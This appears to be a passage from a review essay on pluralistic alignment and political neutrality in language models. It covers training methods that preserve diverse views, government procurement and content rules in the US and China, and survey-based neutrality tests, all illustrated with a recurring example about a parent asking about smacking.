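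Ratto and colleagues propose organising a response around social roles instead of a list of opinions. In healthcare, a clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate have different duties and rely on different evidence, so they disagree for reasons that a list of opinions would hide. For the parent, the roles might be a paediatrician, a teacher and somebody who speaks for her son, whom a survey of adults leaves out. The developer would still have to choose the roles, which Ratto and colleagues call "a governance decision". They recommend recording why a system used a role and whether anyone contested it.

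The difficulty is older than language models. The philosopher John Rawls held that a state may justify its basic use of power only with principles that all reasonable citizens can accept, whether or not those principles are true. Estlund (1998) asked in *The Insularity of the Reasonable* what justifies this rule. Since the rule is part of the justification, it applies to itself, and reasonable citizens must be able to accept it. But their acceptance can't be what makes the rule right, because that would assume that acceptance by reasonable people is what matters, which is the point in question.

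Estlund makes this clearer by replacing reasonable people with redheads. The rule would then admit only principles that every redhead accepts. Many redheads would reject this rule for the same reasons anyone else would, so it would fail its own test. To pass, the rule must name a group whose members all accept their own group's authority to decide which principles are admitted. A small sect might meet that condition, but it would not follow that the sect should decide anything for other people. Estlund concludes that defenders of the rule must claim that it is true, not merely that reasonable people accept it.

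A developer who restricts an assistant to reasonable views is in a similar position. Surveys can establish which views people hold and which they consider reasonable, but not that these people's judgement should decide what the parent gets to read.

### Is a pluralistic response still fairer?

Defenders of pluralism can accept all this. Sorensen and colleagues concede that pluralism "may never be completely neutral" and claim only that it can be a fairer way to respond. One reason, which Gabriel gives, is that designing AI around a single moral doctrine would impose its values on everyone who rejects them. An assistant that explains three approaches to discipline imposes less on the parent than one that picks an approach for her. People who oppose all smacking may object to seeing it listed, but the response also gives their view and their reasons for it.

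Estlund's argument also helps the defenders. He didn't think resting on a moral claim was a reason to abandon Rawls's approach, which in his view needs only "a single point of contact with the moral truth" and can remain tolerant about everything else. A developer could likewise defend one commitment, such as the claim that people deserve to hear the views their fellow citizens reasonably hold, without taking a position on each question they argue about. An assistant also needs less justification than a state, because it doesn't force the parent to follow its advice.

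Another objection, from Kasirzadeh, is that trying to make pluralism the approach everyone should use contradicts pluralism. But value pluralism, unlike relativism, doesn't treat all approaches as equally good, so a pluralist can consistently prefer an assistant that explains several values to one that hides most of them.

Wu and Bodhwani's more practical advice is to keep the description of people's views separate from the decision about what to do with them. A model that estimates public opinion should reproduce the actual share of people who hold each view, while a tool for public debate may deliberately give neglected arguments more space. The developer of the parent's assistant could publish both the finding that 20% of people reject all punishment and its policy of giving their view as much space as the others. Critics could then dispute the policy without disputing the survey.

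How well this defence works depends on what people disagree about. Almost nobody would object if the assistant left beating with a belt off its list of options. When people agree on the limits, pluralism lets a developer avoid the more contested question of which remaining approach is best. It helps much less when they disagree about the limits. In a country that has just banned smacking, one side may see it as ordinary discipline and the other as assault. A developer who decides whether the assistant should include smacking among the options is then deciding much of what the two sides are arguing about.

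## Can models be trained to keep disagreement?

A developer who has decided which views the assistant should represent still has to train it to express them. This is harder if ordinary post-training removes views the base model could express. Researchers disagree about how often that happens, partly because they measure different things.

### Does post-training narrow a model's views?

Models' replies vary less than people's preferences do. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 language models with about 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four replies to everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations. Most sets of replies differed along one of two dimensions that researchers use to compare values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values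 to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. The models' English replies were almost all secular and self-expressive, and only 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions.

The study probably overstates the contrast. Each person saw 20 of the 60 requests, and only about 14 of those concerned these two dimensions, so chance alone would spread people's average scores more than the models', which covered every request. The main analysis also left out cases where people chose a Llama model's default reply, and in those cases they may have liked what models usually write. The study also doesn't show that post-training is responsible, because it compared the models with people, not with their base versions.

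Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared a small Llama 2 model before and after post-training. They sampled five answers from each version to each of 434 questions on controversial topics. Distributional pluralism fell, in that the post-trained model's answers resembled one another more. But Overton pluralism rose, as far more of the answers presented both sides, whereas most of the base model's answers gave only a yes or a no. The post-trained model's answers were also about eleven times as long. On 50 other open-ended questions, the content that appeared only in the base model's answers was mostly unhelpful.

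However, GPT-4 judged which answers were helpful, and its own post-training may lead it to mark down blunt, one-sided answers that some people would endorse. An answer labelled "both" also may not treat both sides well.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, after each stage of training. In the version trained to reason before answering, variety of meaning fell by 78% on prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and contested topics. But this measure compares whole answers, so 16 replies that all explained both sides of smacking children would count as having almost no variety. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which perspectives a model has lost.

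On tasks with checkable answers, they could measure how much of the drop in variety came from losing wrong answers and how much from narrowing among correct ones. Narrowing among correct answers made up less than 10% of the drop on one programming test, but 83% on a test of following instructions. They conclude that the drop is part "harmful collapse" and part "quality control", in proportions that depend on the task. Doing the same calculation for replies about smacking would require first deciding which replies are wrong.

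A model that no longer expresses a view by default may still be able to express it when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this by training models towards one side. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, in which one option reflected, for example, individualism and the other collectivism. With supervised fine-tuning, three models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to.

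In most of these failures, the model also failed to recognise which answer matched the requested view. A short round of extra training on recognising the views raised both recognition and the ability to follow instructions from near zero to over 90% in one model, which largely kept its trained default. A developer could therefore give the assistant a default view of smacking and still let the parent ask for another. The experiment used a much more one-sided signal than commercial training does, so it shows that post-training can remove access to a view but doesn't measure how often this has happened.

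### A view has to be in the data first

Every method that learns from comparisons depends on which replies people get to compare. If all four replies to the parent suggest a calm talk, a rater who believes in firm discipline can't record that preference. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional reply only 15% of the time on average, and a security-minded one 30%.

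They raised the shares to 60% and 53% simply by asking a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values". They then tried to train models towards each end of the two dimensions. With ordinary candidate replies, even from 21 different models, the trained models beat their original versions only about half the time. With the more varied replies, they won around 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and scored the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn GPT-4o's version of traditional values, which traditional people may not share. The developer also has to decide which kinds of variety matter, because candidate replies that vary in religiosity may still all reject smacking.

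### Protecting the worst-off group

Once the data contain several views, training has to avoid merging them into one score. An early proposal came from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Their method works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a number of groups and creates a reward model for each.
2. An algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
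3. Each reward model trains on its own raters' choices, and the algorithm repeats the assignment until the groups settle.
4. While the language model trains, the algorithm keeps finding the group whose average reward is lowest and adjusts the model to please that group.

GPT-4 simulated the raters in the main experiments. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model correctly predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. A language model trained on that reward beat its starting version 55% of the time by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. With the new method, the figures were 58% and 60%. These numbers are rough because the test had only 50 prompts. But the minority also did better on two other pairs of preferences, and the majority did no worse.

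A result this good is possible only when one reply can please both groups. In a smaller experiment, most raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both positive and short. A reply to the parent can't both allow smacking and rule it out.

The earlier example of the split raters shows what the method would do with a real conflict. The group that accepted a light smack scored that answer 2.20 points above the alternative, and the group that opposed it scored ruling it out 1.39 points higher. Suppose each group gives its less preferred answer a score of zero, and the assistant accepts smacking with probability p. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the worse-off group does best when both groups get the same average reward:

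2.20 × p = 1.39 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 0.39

The assistant would accept smacking 39% of the time, although 60% of the raters belong to the group that favours it. The sizes of the groups don't affect this result. But it does depend on where zero lies on each group's scale, and the raters' comparisons determine only the gap between a group's two scores. If each group's scores were centred on zero, the same rule would have the assistant accept smacking 50% of the time. Both versions fit the raters' choices equally well, so the designer has to decide how to compare one group's satisfaction with another's, as well as how many groups there are.

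The rule can also be dangerous because it protects a group regardless of what the group wants. If the algorithm found a group of raters who liked advice to punish children with a belt, training would favour that group whenever it was the least satisfied.

### Combining models of different communities

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, kept the main model as it was and gave it advisers. They trained six small models on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media, one model for each combination. When a question arrives, each small model writes a comment. The main model can then summarise all the comments, pick the one that best fits a perspective the user has asked for, or answer once after reading each comment. In the last case, a formula combines the resulting probabilities:

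final probability = sum of (community's weight × probability after reading its comment)

If the main model labels smacking acceptable 30% of the time when given one community's comment and 70% when given another's, equal weights give 50%, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 38%. Feng and colleagues suggest using population shares as the weights, such as the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents. Someone could reasonably prefer the proportions among parents, or want to add a community that speaks for children.

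Summaries made this way covered more of a list of relevant values than the best alternative method did, by 28% with one main model and 50% with another. But on average, only about half of the six extra models' comments appeared in the main model's answers, and a third of its sentences contained nothing from those comments. Running the extra models also makes every answer more expensive.

Feng and colleagues warn that a badly designed set of communities could reinforce stereotypes. In a later version, they trained one cultural model per continent, so a single model represented everyone in Africa. They also warn that hateful groups might seek representation. Because adding a community is technically easy, the decision about which ones to admit matters more.

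### Rewarding a reply for covering more views

Newer work trains a single model to present several views itself. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, reward a reply for the range of views it contains. They started from a dataset of everyday situations, each with several perspectives that a language model had written and people had checked. After removing near-duplicates, they made sure every situation had at least five.

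A model first learns from about 16,000 examples to list perspectives and then summarise them. During reinforcement learning, a second program compares each listed perspective with the reference list. A match counts only if the two sentences are each other's closest match and similar enough, so a model can't earn credit several times by rephrasing one view. The reward has three parts:

- Coverage, the share of reference perspectives that the reply matches, earns up to 1.5 points.
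- Uniqueness, the share of listed perspectives that differ from one another, earns up to 0.3 points.
- Correct formatting earns up to 0.2 points.

The table shows how well replies covered the reference perspectives in new situations from the same dataset. A separate model estimated how strongly each reply implied each perspective, on a scale up to 100.

| Model | Method | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|
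| **Qwen3-8B** | Asked for several perspectives | 27.3 |
| **GPT-5.4** | Asked for several perspectives | 39.2 |
| **Modular Pluralism** | Six community models and a 14-billion-parameter main model | 39.2 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | Trained with the new reward | 47.2 |

The trained model did this without being told to give several views. GPT-5.4 also rated its answers higher on average for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factuality than those the same model gave when prompted (4.73 against 4.37), so the extra coverage didn't make the answers less useful by that measure.

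The results depended on the balance between coverage and uniqueness in the reward. Without the uniqueness reward, a smaller model's replies grew longer during training, with no gain in coverage. When uniqueness and coverage had equal weight, the model's coverage score fell from 54.6 to 43.7 on situations with five reference views. The five-to-one ratio that Fu and colleagues chose worked best in their tests, but those tests used the same reference lists to define success.

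Deciding which perspectives go on those lists is the more contested choice. A model earns no coverage points for presenting a perspective that isn't on the list, however many people hold it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may favour the values of majority groups. The reward also has no term for safety, so if a list of views on discipline included using a belt, a model would earn points for presenting that view.

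### Matching a population's answers

A model can instead learn how often people give each answer. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026), the training data are the results of opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. If 50% of people chose option A, 30% chose B and 20% chose C, ordinary fine-tuning on the most popular answer would teach the model to say A. Jo trained on all three shares by minimising

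loss = − sum of (share of people who chose an option × log of the model's probability for it)

The training loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the survey's shares. Jo trained a very small Llama model this way and measured the distance between its probabilities and the survey's shares, counting confusion between neighbouring answers as a smaller error than confusion between opposite ones. On questions the model hadn't seen, training reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.13.

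A simpler method is to change the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more or less random without changing their order of likelihood. The best single temperature reduced the distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but this requires knowing the survey results already. The training therefore taught the model something about which opinions are common, and didn't just make it less confident.

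It also lowered the model's accuracy in almost all of the 15 general-knowledge subjects that Jo reports. In another experiment, Jo trained the model on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess what 100 people said in a survey. Its general knowledge improved, but it broke off about a third of its short stories early and often told jokes without the punchline.

The target doesn't have to come from a survey. Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose how often each view should appear, then train for reward while penalising departures from that mix. In theory, when the penalty matters, the final share of each view is proportional to

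(its share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) × (its target share)^α

where α runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it exactly). Suppose ordinary training would make the assistant accept smacking 99% of the time, and the developer wants the raters' 62%. With α = 0.5 the result is still 93%, and even with α = 0.9 it is 71%. Within each view, the method keeps the same relative preference for better replies.

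In two early experiments, a practical version of the method moved a small Llama model's answers closer to the chosen mix on one dimension of values while rewarding one side of another dimension. It measured the mix across all relevant questions together, because that takes fewer samples. A model could therefore reach a half-and-half target by always accepting smacking for hitting and always rejecting it for lying. Dierking and colleagues think a pooled target is arguably more natural, but parents who asked such a model only about hitting would never see the other view.

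Developers who use surveys must choose a reference population, while those who choose their own target set the share of each view directly. Neither method stops the model from repeating a popular but harmful view.

### Do the gains carry over?

New questions from the same source are the easiest case. Jo's model did almost as well on unseen survey questions (a distance of 0.13) as on those in its training data (0.12). When Jo trained it on one topic and tested it on another, the match improved for nearly every pair of topics, and most for related ones such as politics and trust in institutions.

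The gains from training shrink when the test differs more from the training data. On their own data, Fu and colleagues' training raised Qwen3-8B's coverage by 73% over prompting, but on a version of OvertonBench it raised coverage by only 27%, from 0.337 to 0.428. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, at 0.441, with a prompt alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the scoring, so the result doesn't show whether more people would feel represented.

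Changing the form of the answer can matter more than changing the topic. After the survey training, Jo saw no clear difference in how the model answered open questions, including one on the death penalty. This was an informal check of a small model, but it suggests that an assistant could match a national survey on smacking when choosing between lettered options and still give the parent the same advice as before.

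Groups that the designers left out benefit least. Feng and colleagues drew their political communities mostly from American sources, and their method reduced the distance from survey answers by 26% for the United States but only 9% for Nigeria. With the base version of one main model, the method made the match for Nigeria worse. Adding the African cultural model reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by about 7%, so the system could improve for these countries once someone had noticed the gap and collected suitable text.

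Collecting opinions from every group is expensive, so Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) propose in *ALPHA* to learn them from behaviour instead. They trained models on 1.5 million advertisements and data on which ages, genders and American states saw them most. States whose residents saw similar advertisements also tended to give similar survey answers (correlation 0.87), and the researchers report that the trained models did well on unseen surveys, topics and periods. But people see an advertisement partly because advertisers aim it at them. The researchers corrected for the size of each group but not for this targeting, so if companies advertise parenting products mainly to women, a model may learn the companies' assumptions about mothers along with the mothers' opinions.

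## Can a language model be politically neutral?

Suppose the parent's country is about to vote on banning smacking, and she asks the assistant whether the ban is a good idea. She may not mind if its advice on discipline leans one way, but she might object if it tried to influence her vote. Political neutrality means not favouring one political view over others. Researchers, governments and AI companies now test models for neutrality, but in different ways, so a model can pass one test and fail another.

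### Is full neutrality impossible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can be fully neutral. They give four theoretical reasons:

- Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility.
- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is also a position. A law that banned only smacks that leave a mark would have supporters and opponents like any other.
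- Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can confirm that an action was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

They also give technical reasons. Training data and raters have political leanings, which the model may absorb. Models also generate text partly at random, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer.

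The argument about silence relies on a standard of neutrality that even a fair referee would fail. The point about moderate views shows that a developer can't make a model neutral by giving it centrist opinions, but a model can also report the arguments without adopting any of them. Neutrality is still possible even if hidden intentions make it hard to verify. The point about tolerance is harder to answer, since someone who regards smacking as assault may deny that its defenders deserve a respectful hearing.

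Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They think developers still have good reasons to aim for some neutrality, because it leaves people free to make up their own minds and because it is often hard to know which view is best. They also list reasons against aiming for it. Many users prefer models that agree with them, and treating both sides equally may bring in misinformation if one side's sources are less reliable. They propose eight partial substitutes for full neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system, and one to all the AI models that people use.

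| Technique | What it could mean for the vote on smacking | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal** | The assistant declines to discuss the ban. | The parent gets no help. |
| **Avoidance** | It describes the current law but doesn't assess the ban. | Stating the current law may sound like endorsing it. |
| **Reasonable pluralism** | It presents every reasonable view. | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable. |
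| **Output transparency** | It argues for one side and labels the answer as biased. | The label doesn't remove the bias. |
| **Uniform neutrality** | It gives everyone nearly the same answer, whatever information it has about them. | Users have less control. |
| **Reflective neutrality** | Each user gets a model that shares her leanings. | It doesn't treat all views impartially. |
| **System transparency** | The developer tells users which way the whole system leans. | The system still leans that way. |
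| **Neutrality through diversity** | Different companies' models lean in different directions. | It is hard for users to interpret. |

These techniques are better seen as different kinds of neutrality than as degrees of one kind. An assistant that told every user to vote for the ban would satisfy uniform neutrality. Reflective neutrality would require it to tell supporters and opponents different things, which uniform neutrality forbids. Diversity across companies could be high even if each model were partisan, and a parent who used only one model would hear only one side. A developer who promises "some neutrality" therefore has to say which kind.

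### Neutrality as a condition of sale

In the United States, companies that sell language models to the federal government now have to deal with official definitions of neutrality. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 in July 2025, and the text appears in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs agencies to buy only models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles":

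- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", which stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

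The order covers only what the government buys, and it acknowledges that the government should be hesitant to regulate models on the private market.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, explained how to apply the order. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, and a summary document about the model, system or data. Agencies that want more assurance can also ask about system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before a user's message), content filters, bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. Agencies had until 11 March 2026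 to update their purchasing policies. The memo exempts national security systems and lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

Agencies have since written their own versions. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) introduced a contract clause under which a system may not, by default, "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint." Vendors must test for bias, using pairs of prompts where feasible, and check every year that the system still complies. If a vendor doesn't fix a serious problem in time, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

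The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies use, changed its wording several times. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), repeated the order's reference to diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma. The June version dropped that reference but still required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool", according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the draft, partly because of the unbiased AI principles.

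The final clause mostly leaves out the principles. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause instead requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, and no longer bans partisan judgements. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. A vendor could therefore fail a test for ideological content even though the clause no longer explains what counts as ideological. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and the law firm Wiley expects formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

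In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) welcomes the aim of OMB's memo but criticises its enforcement. Vendors mostly evaluate themselves, and agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok's organisation and others complained to OMB that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had promoted a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust denial talking points. The government still expanded its use of Grok. GSA's right to run its own tests partly answers the criticism about self-evaluation, but only for contracts that include the new clause.

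The order may not be neutral by its own terms. Its introduction describes DEI as including "concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", which many Americans regard as sound and many others reject. A model trained to avoid these ideas would violate the Energy Department's rule, because it would disfavour a viewpoint. But the order doesn't require models to argue against DEI, and a model that explained both sides of a dispute about racism would comply. One of the order's examples, an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings, concerns accuracy more than ideology. Still, DEI is the order's only example of a dogma, so a vendor who wants to keep a contract has more reason to look for bias in favour of DEI than bias against it. OMB left out the DEI example when it restated the principle.

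The order also allows partisan judgements that users can readily see, and directs OMB to let vendors comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Fisher and colleagues would call this transparency. Disclosure is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't remove the bias. The order bans only judgements that developers build in intentionally, so it doesn't cover a lean that a model picked up from its raters without anybody noticing. The Energy Department's clause does cover this, because it applies to how the system behaves by default.

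### Core socialist values

China requires providers and users of public generative AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values", so its rules don't aim for neutrality (Article 4, in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). A national standard that took effect in November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), lists violations that companies can check for. These include content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the national image, undermines national unity, promotes terrorism or pornography, or spreads harmful false information.

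The standard covers training data as well as answers. A company may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. At least 90% of a finished model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, which also include discrimination and violations of privacy. To test this, the standard recommends a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly, and a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

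A model can't pass by refusing every political question. The standard describes one bank of at least 500 questions that a model must refuse and another of at least 500 that it shouldn't refuse. The second bank has to cover China's political system, beliefs, culture and history, so a Chinese assistant should answer an ordinary question about the country's political system, but without harming the national image.

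This rule isn't meant to be neutral, since it names the values it protects. Within those limits, an assistant could treat both sides of many disputes fairly, including a dispute about smacking, and the standard also bans discrimination on the basis of beliefs. But the limits protect the authorities who set them, so the rule is least neutral on questions about how the country should be governed. The American order has a smaller version of this problem, since an administration used it to label its opponents' ideas as dogma. But Americans can still use any model the government declines to buy, whereas the Chinese rules cover services offered to the public. China is also extending its rules to humanlike chatbots. Scientific American reported that a draft required them to espouse core socialist values too, and Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic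 AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) gives 15 July 2026 as the date the final measures came into force.

### Equal approval from both sides

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define neutrality by whether people who disagree would accept the same answer, which neither government asks. They argue that the purpose of neutrality in mediation is to keep the trust of both sides, so a neutral answer should win as much approval as possible from people with opposing views, and equal approval from each side.

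Suppose supporters and opponents of the smacking ban rate four replies from 0 to 1:

| Reply | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Argues for the ban** | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| **Argues against the ban** | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| **Explains both cases** | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| **Declines to answer** | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The definition works in two steps. The first keeps only the replies on the Pareto frontier, this time with the two sides' approval as the things to trade off. Declining to answer drops out, because explaining both cases does better with everyone. The second step picks the remaining reply with the smallest gap between the two sides:

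neutral reply = the reply on the frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores. Stray and colleagues call this the point of maximum equal approval. Explaining both cases wins here with a gap of 0.02. Refusal has no gap at all, which shows why equality alone isn't enough.

The definition itself contains contestable values. It gives both sides equal weight even if one has ten times as many members, though Stray and colleagues note that a developer could use proportional weights instead. It also favours whichever side is harder to please. Suppose opponents of the ban distrusted AI and rated every reply 0.1 lower. A reply that explained both cases would then score 0.68 and 0.56, and one that leaned slightly towards the opponents would count as more neutral, even though nobody's view of smacking had changed.

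To test the definition, Stray and colleagues built a dataset called PARETO. They chose 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and immigration, and found a standard survey question for each that separates the two sides. They took ten questions per issue from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan. Five models answered all 200 questions: GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote three more answers to each question. Two argued for opposite sides, and a balanced one gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that people can reasonably disagree. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since, so the results may not describe the models people use now.

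The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each stated their position on four issues and read one answer on each issue without knowing its source. They rated how much they agreed with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings. The table shows average approval across all 20 issues, from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"). The last column shows how often each kind of answer ranked as the most neutral of the eight.

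| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Most neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude, default** | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% of issues |
| **Gemini, default** | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| **GPT, default** | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| **Grok, default** | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| **Llama, default** | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| **GPT, conservative** | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| **GPT, liberal** | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| **GPT, balanced** | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

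By default, four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives, GPT most of all. Grok's scores from the two groups were almost equal, but both groups liked its answers less than the balanced ones. Grok also leaned in different directions on different issues, which its averages don't show. Conservatives preferred its answers on deportation and taxing the wealthy, while liberals preferred its answers on abortion and affirmative action. The other models' leans also varied by issue, and most of them did better with conservatives on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech.

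Both sides approved of the balanced answers only a little less than they approved of answers that took their own side, with an average drop of less than 10%. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on cutting police budgets. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. Another possible reason is that GPT made the conservative case on abortion less well when limited to one short paragraph.

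These results are encouraging for a developer, because a simple instruction to GPT 5.4 closed nearly all of the average gap between the two sides. But "approval" overstates some of the scores. On this scale 0.5 is the midpoint and 0.75 means "agree", so 0.68 is mild approval. Stray and colleagues stress that every issue had at least one answer scoring above 0.60 with both sides, but 0.60 is less than halfway from the midpoint to "agree".

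The disadvantage of balance may also be larger in practice. Participants saw only one answer per issue, so nobody had to choose between a balanced assistant and one that agreed with them. The ranking on any single issue is also uncertain because, if participants split evenly, each kind of answer had only about 93 raters per side, and chance could easily move an average by 0.03.

On average, participants' agreement that an answer was fair was at most 2% lower for balanced answers than for answers that took their side. Stray and colleagues took this to mean that balance has little downside. It also means that people found an answer that argued only their side about as fair as one that argued both. A developer who asked only supporters of the smacking ban whether the assistant was fair would therefore learn very little about its neutrality. The method works because it compares responses from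 people on both sides.

### Perceived slant and the companies' own tests

Most earlier tests measured slant rather than approval. For the Model Slant dataset, Westwood and colleagues (2025) asked people whether a model's answer favoured Democrats or Republicans, and also found that models leaned left. Slant ratings are easier to interpret than approval ratings because people can like an answer and still notice that it is slanted. But a refusal to answer can show no slant and still help nobody, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues found weak evidence that models which seem more neutral represent fewer views.

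Asking whether an answer favours a party can also miss a one-sided answer. In the PARETO data, people's positions on the death penalty and labour unions had little to do with whether they were liberal or conservative overall. So a reply that gave only the case for the death penalty might not seem to favour either party, although opponents would object to it. A test that defines the sides separately for each issue would detect this. It would also work in countries where politics doesn't divide into two camps, although Stray and colleagues tested it only in the United States.

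OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have developed their own tests for political bias and, according to Stray and colleagues, have adjusted their models in response to such tests. Any gap in a test can therefore affect how a model behaves. Stray and colleagues object that the companies consider only the American liberal–conservative divide, don't ask people to judge the answers, and don't rigorously define terms such as "bias" and "balance".

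The US memo and the Energy Department's clause both mention prompt pairs, a method that needs no human judges. A tester might ask for an essay supporting the smacking ban and another opposing it, then compare their length, quality and tone. The test takes little work, is quick to repeat on every new model, and is good at detecting double standards, such as writing one essay and refusing the other. But it measures only whether a model treats the two requests alike, so a model that refused both would pass unless the test also counted refusals. Somebody also has to decide which requests mirror each other, and people may disagree about whether the opposite of "Why is smacking wrong?" is "Why is smacking right?" or "Why should parents decide?"

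### When balance misleads

Like Sorensen and colleagues, Fisher and colleagues worry about false balance, or "both-sidesism". Some participants in the PARETO study complained of it too. One wrote of a balanced answer about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". People rarely disliked the balanced answers strongly (4% of cases, compared with 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided ones), but those who did complained of false balance more often.

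The objection is strongest when one side has the facts wrong. An assistant that gave Holocaust denial a respectful paragraph would be less accurate and no fairer. Stray and colleagues sensibly exclude the most obvious cases of false balance by applying their definition only to disputes about values. They would use it for "do you favor carbon taxes?" but not for "is climate change occurring?" The person who saw only one side to school vouchers, however, was rejecting a view that many other Americans hold. A developer who accepted that complaint would have to accept the same complaint from the other side.

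But few political questions are only about values. Whether to favour a carbon tax depends partly on how much damage emissions do, and whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs it would cost. A balanced answer on either will contain factual claims, and readers may approve of a claim that is false. Stray and colleagues expect that requiring approval from both sides will discourage falsehoods, because each side would object to those that favour the other. That seems plausible when opponents know the facts, but it does not protect against a mistake that both sides believe.

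The standard of maximum equal approval can also discourage including facts that one side dislikes. If good studies showed that smacking makes children more aggressive, and the assistant added this to its reply about the ban, supporters' approval might rise from 0.68 to 0.72 while opponents' fell from 0.66 to 0.56. The reply without the finding would be more neutral by this standard, so a developer who followed it alone would leave the finding out. The truth-seeking principle in the American order would favour keeping it in.

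## Can a fair procedure settle whose values count?

Governments, companies and researchers have written their own definitions of political neutrality without asking people like the parent which one they would accept. One response is to look for a fair way to choose a definition, rather than for the right definition. The parent's two children can agree that one cuts the cake and the other picks first, even if they never agree on what counts as a fair share.

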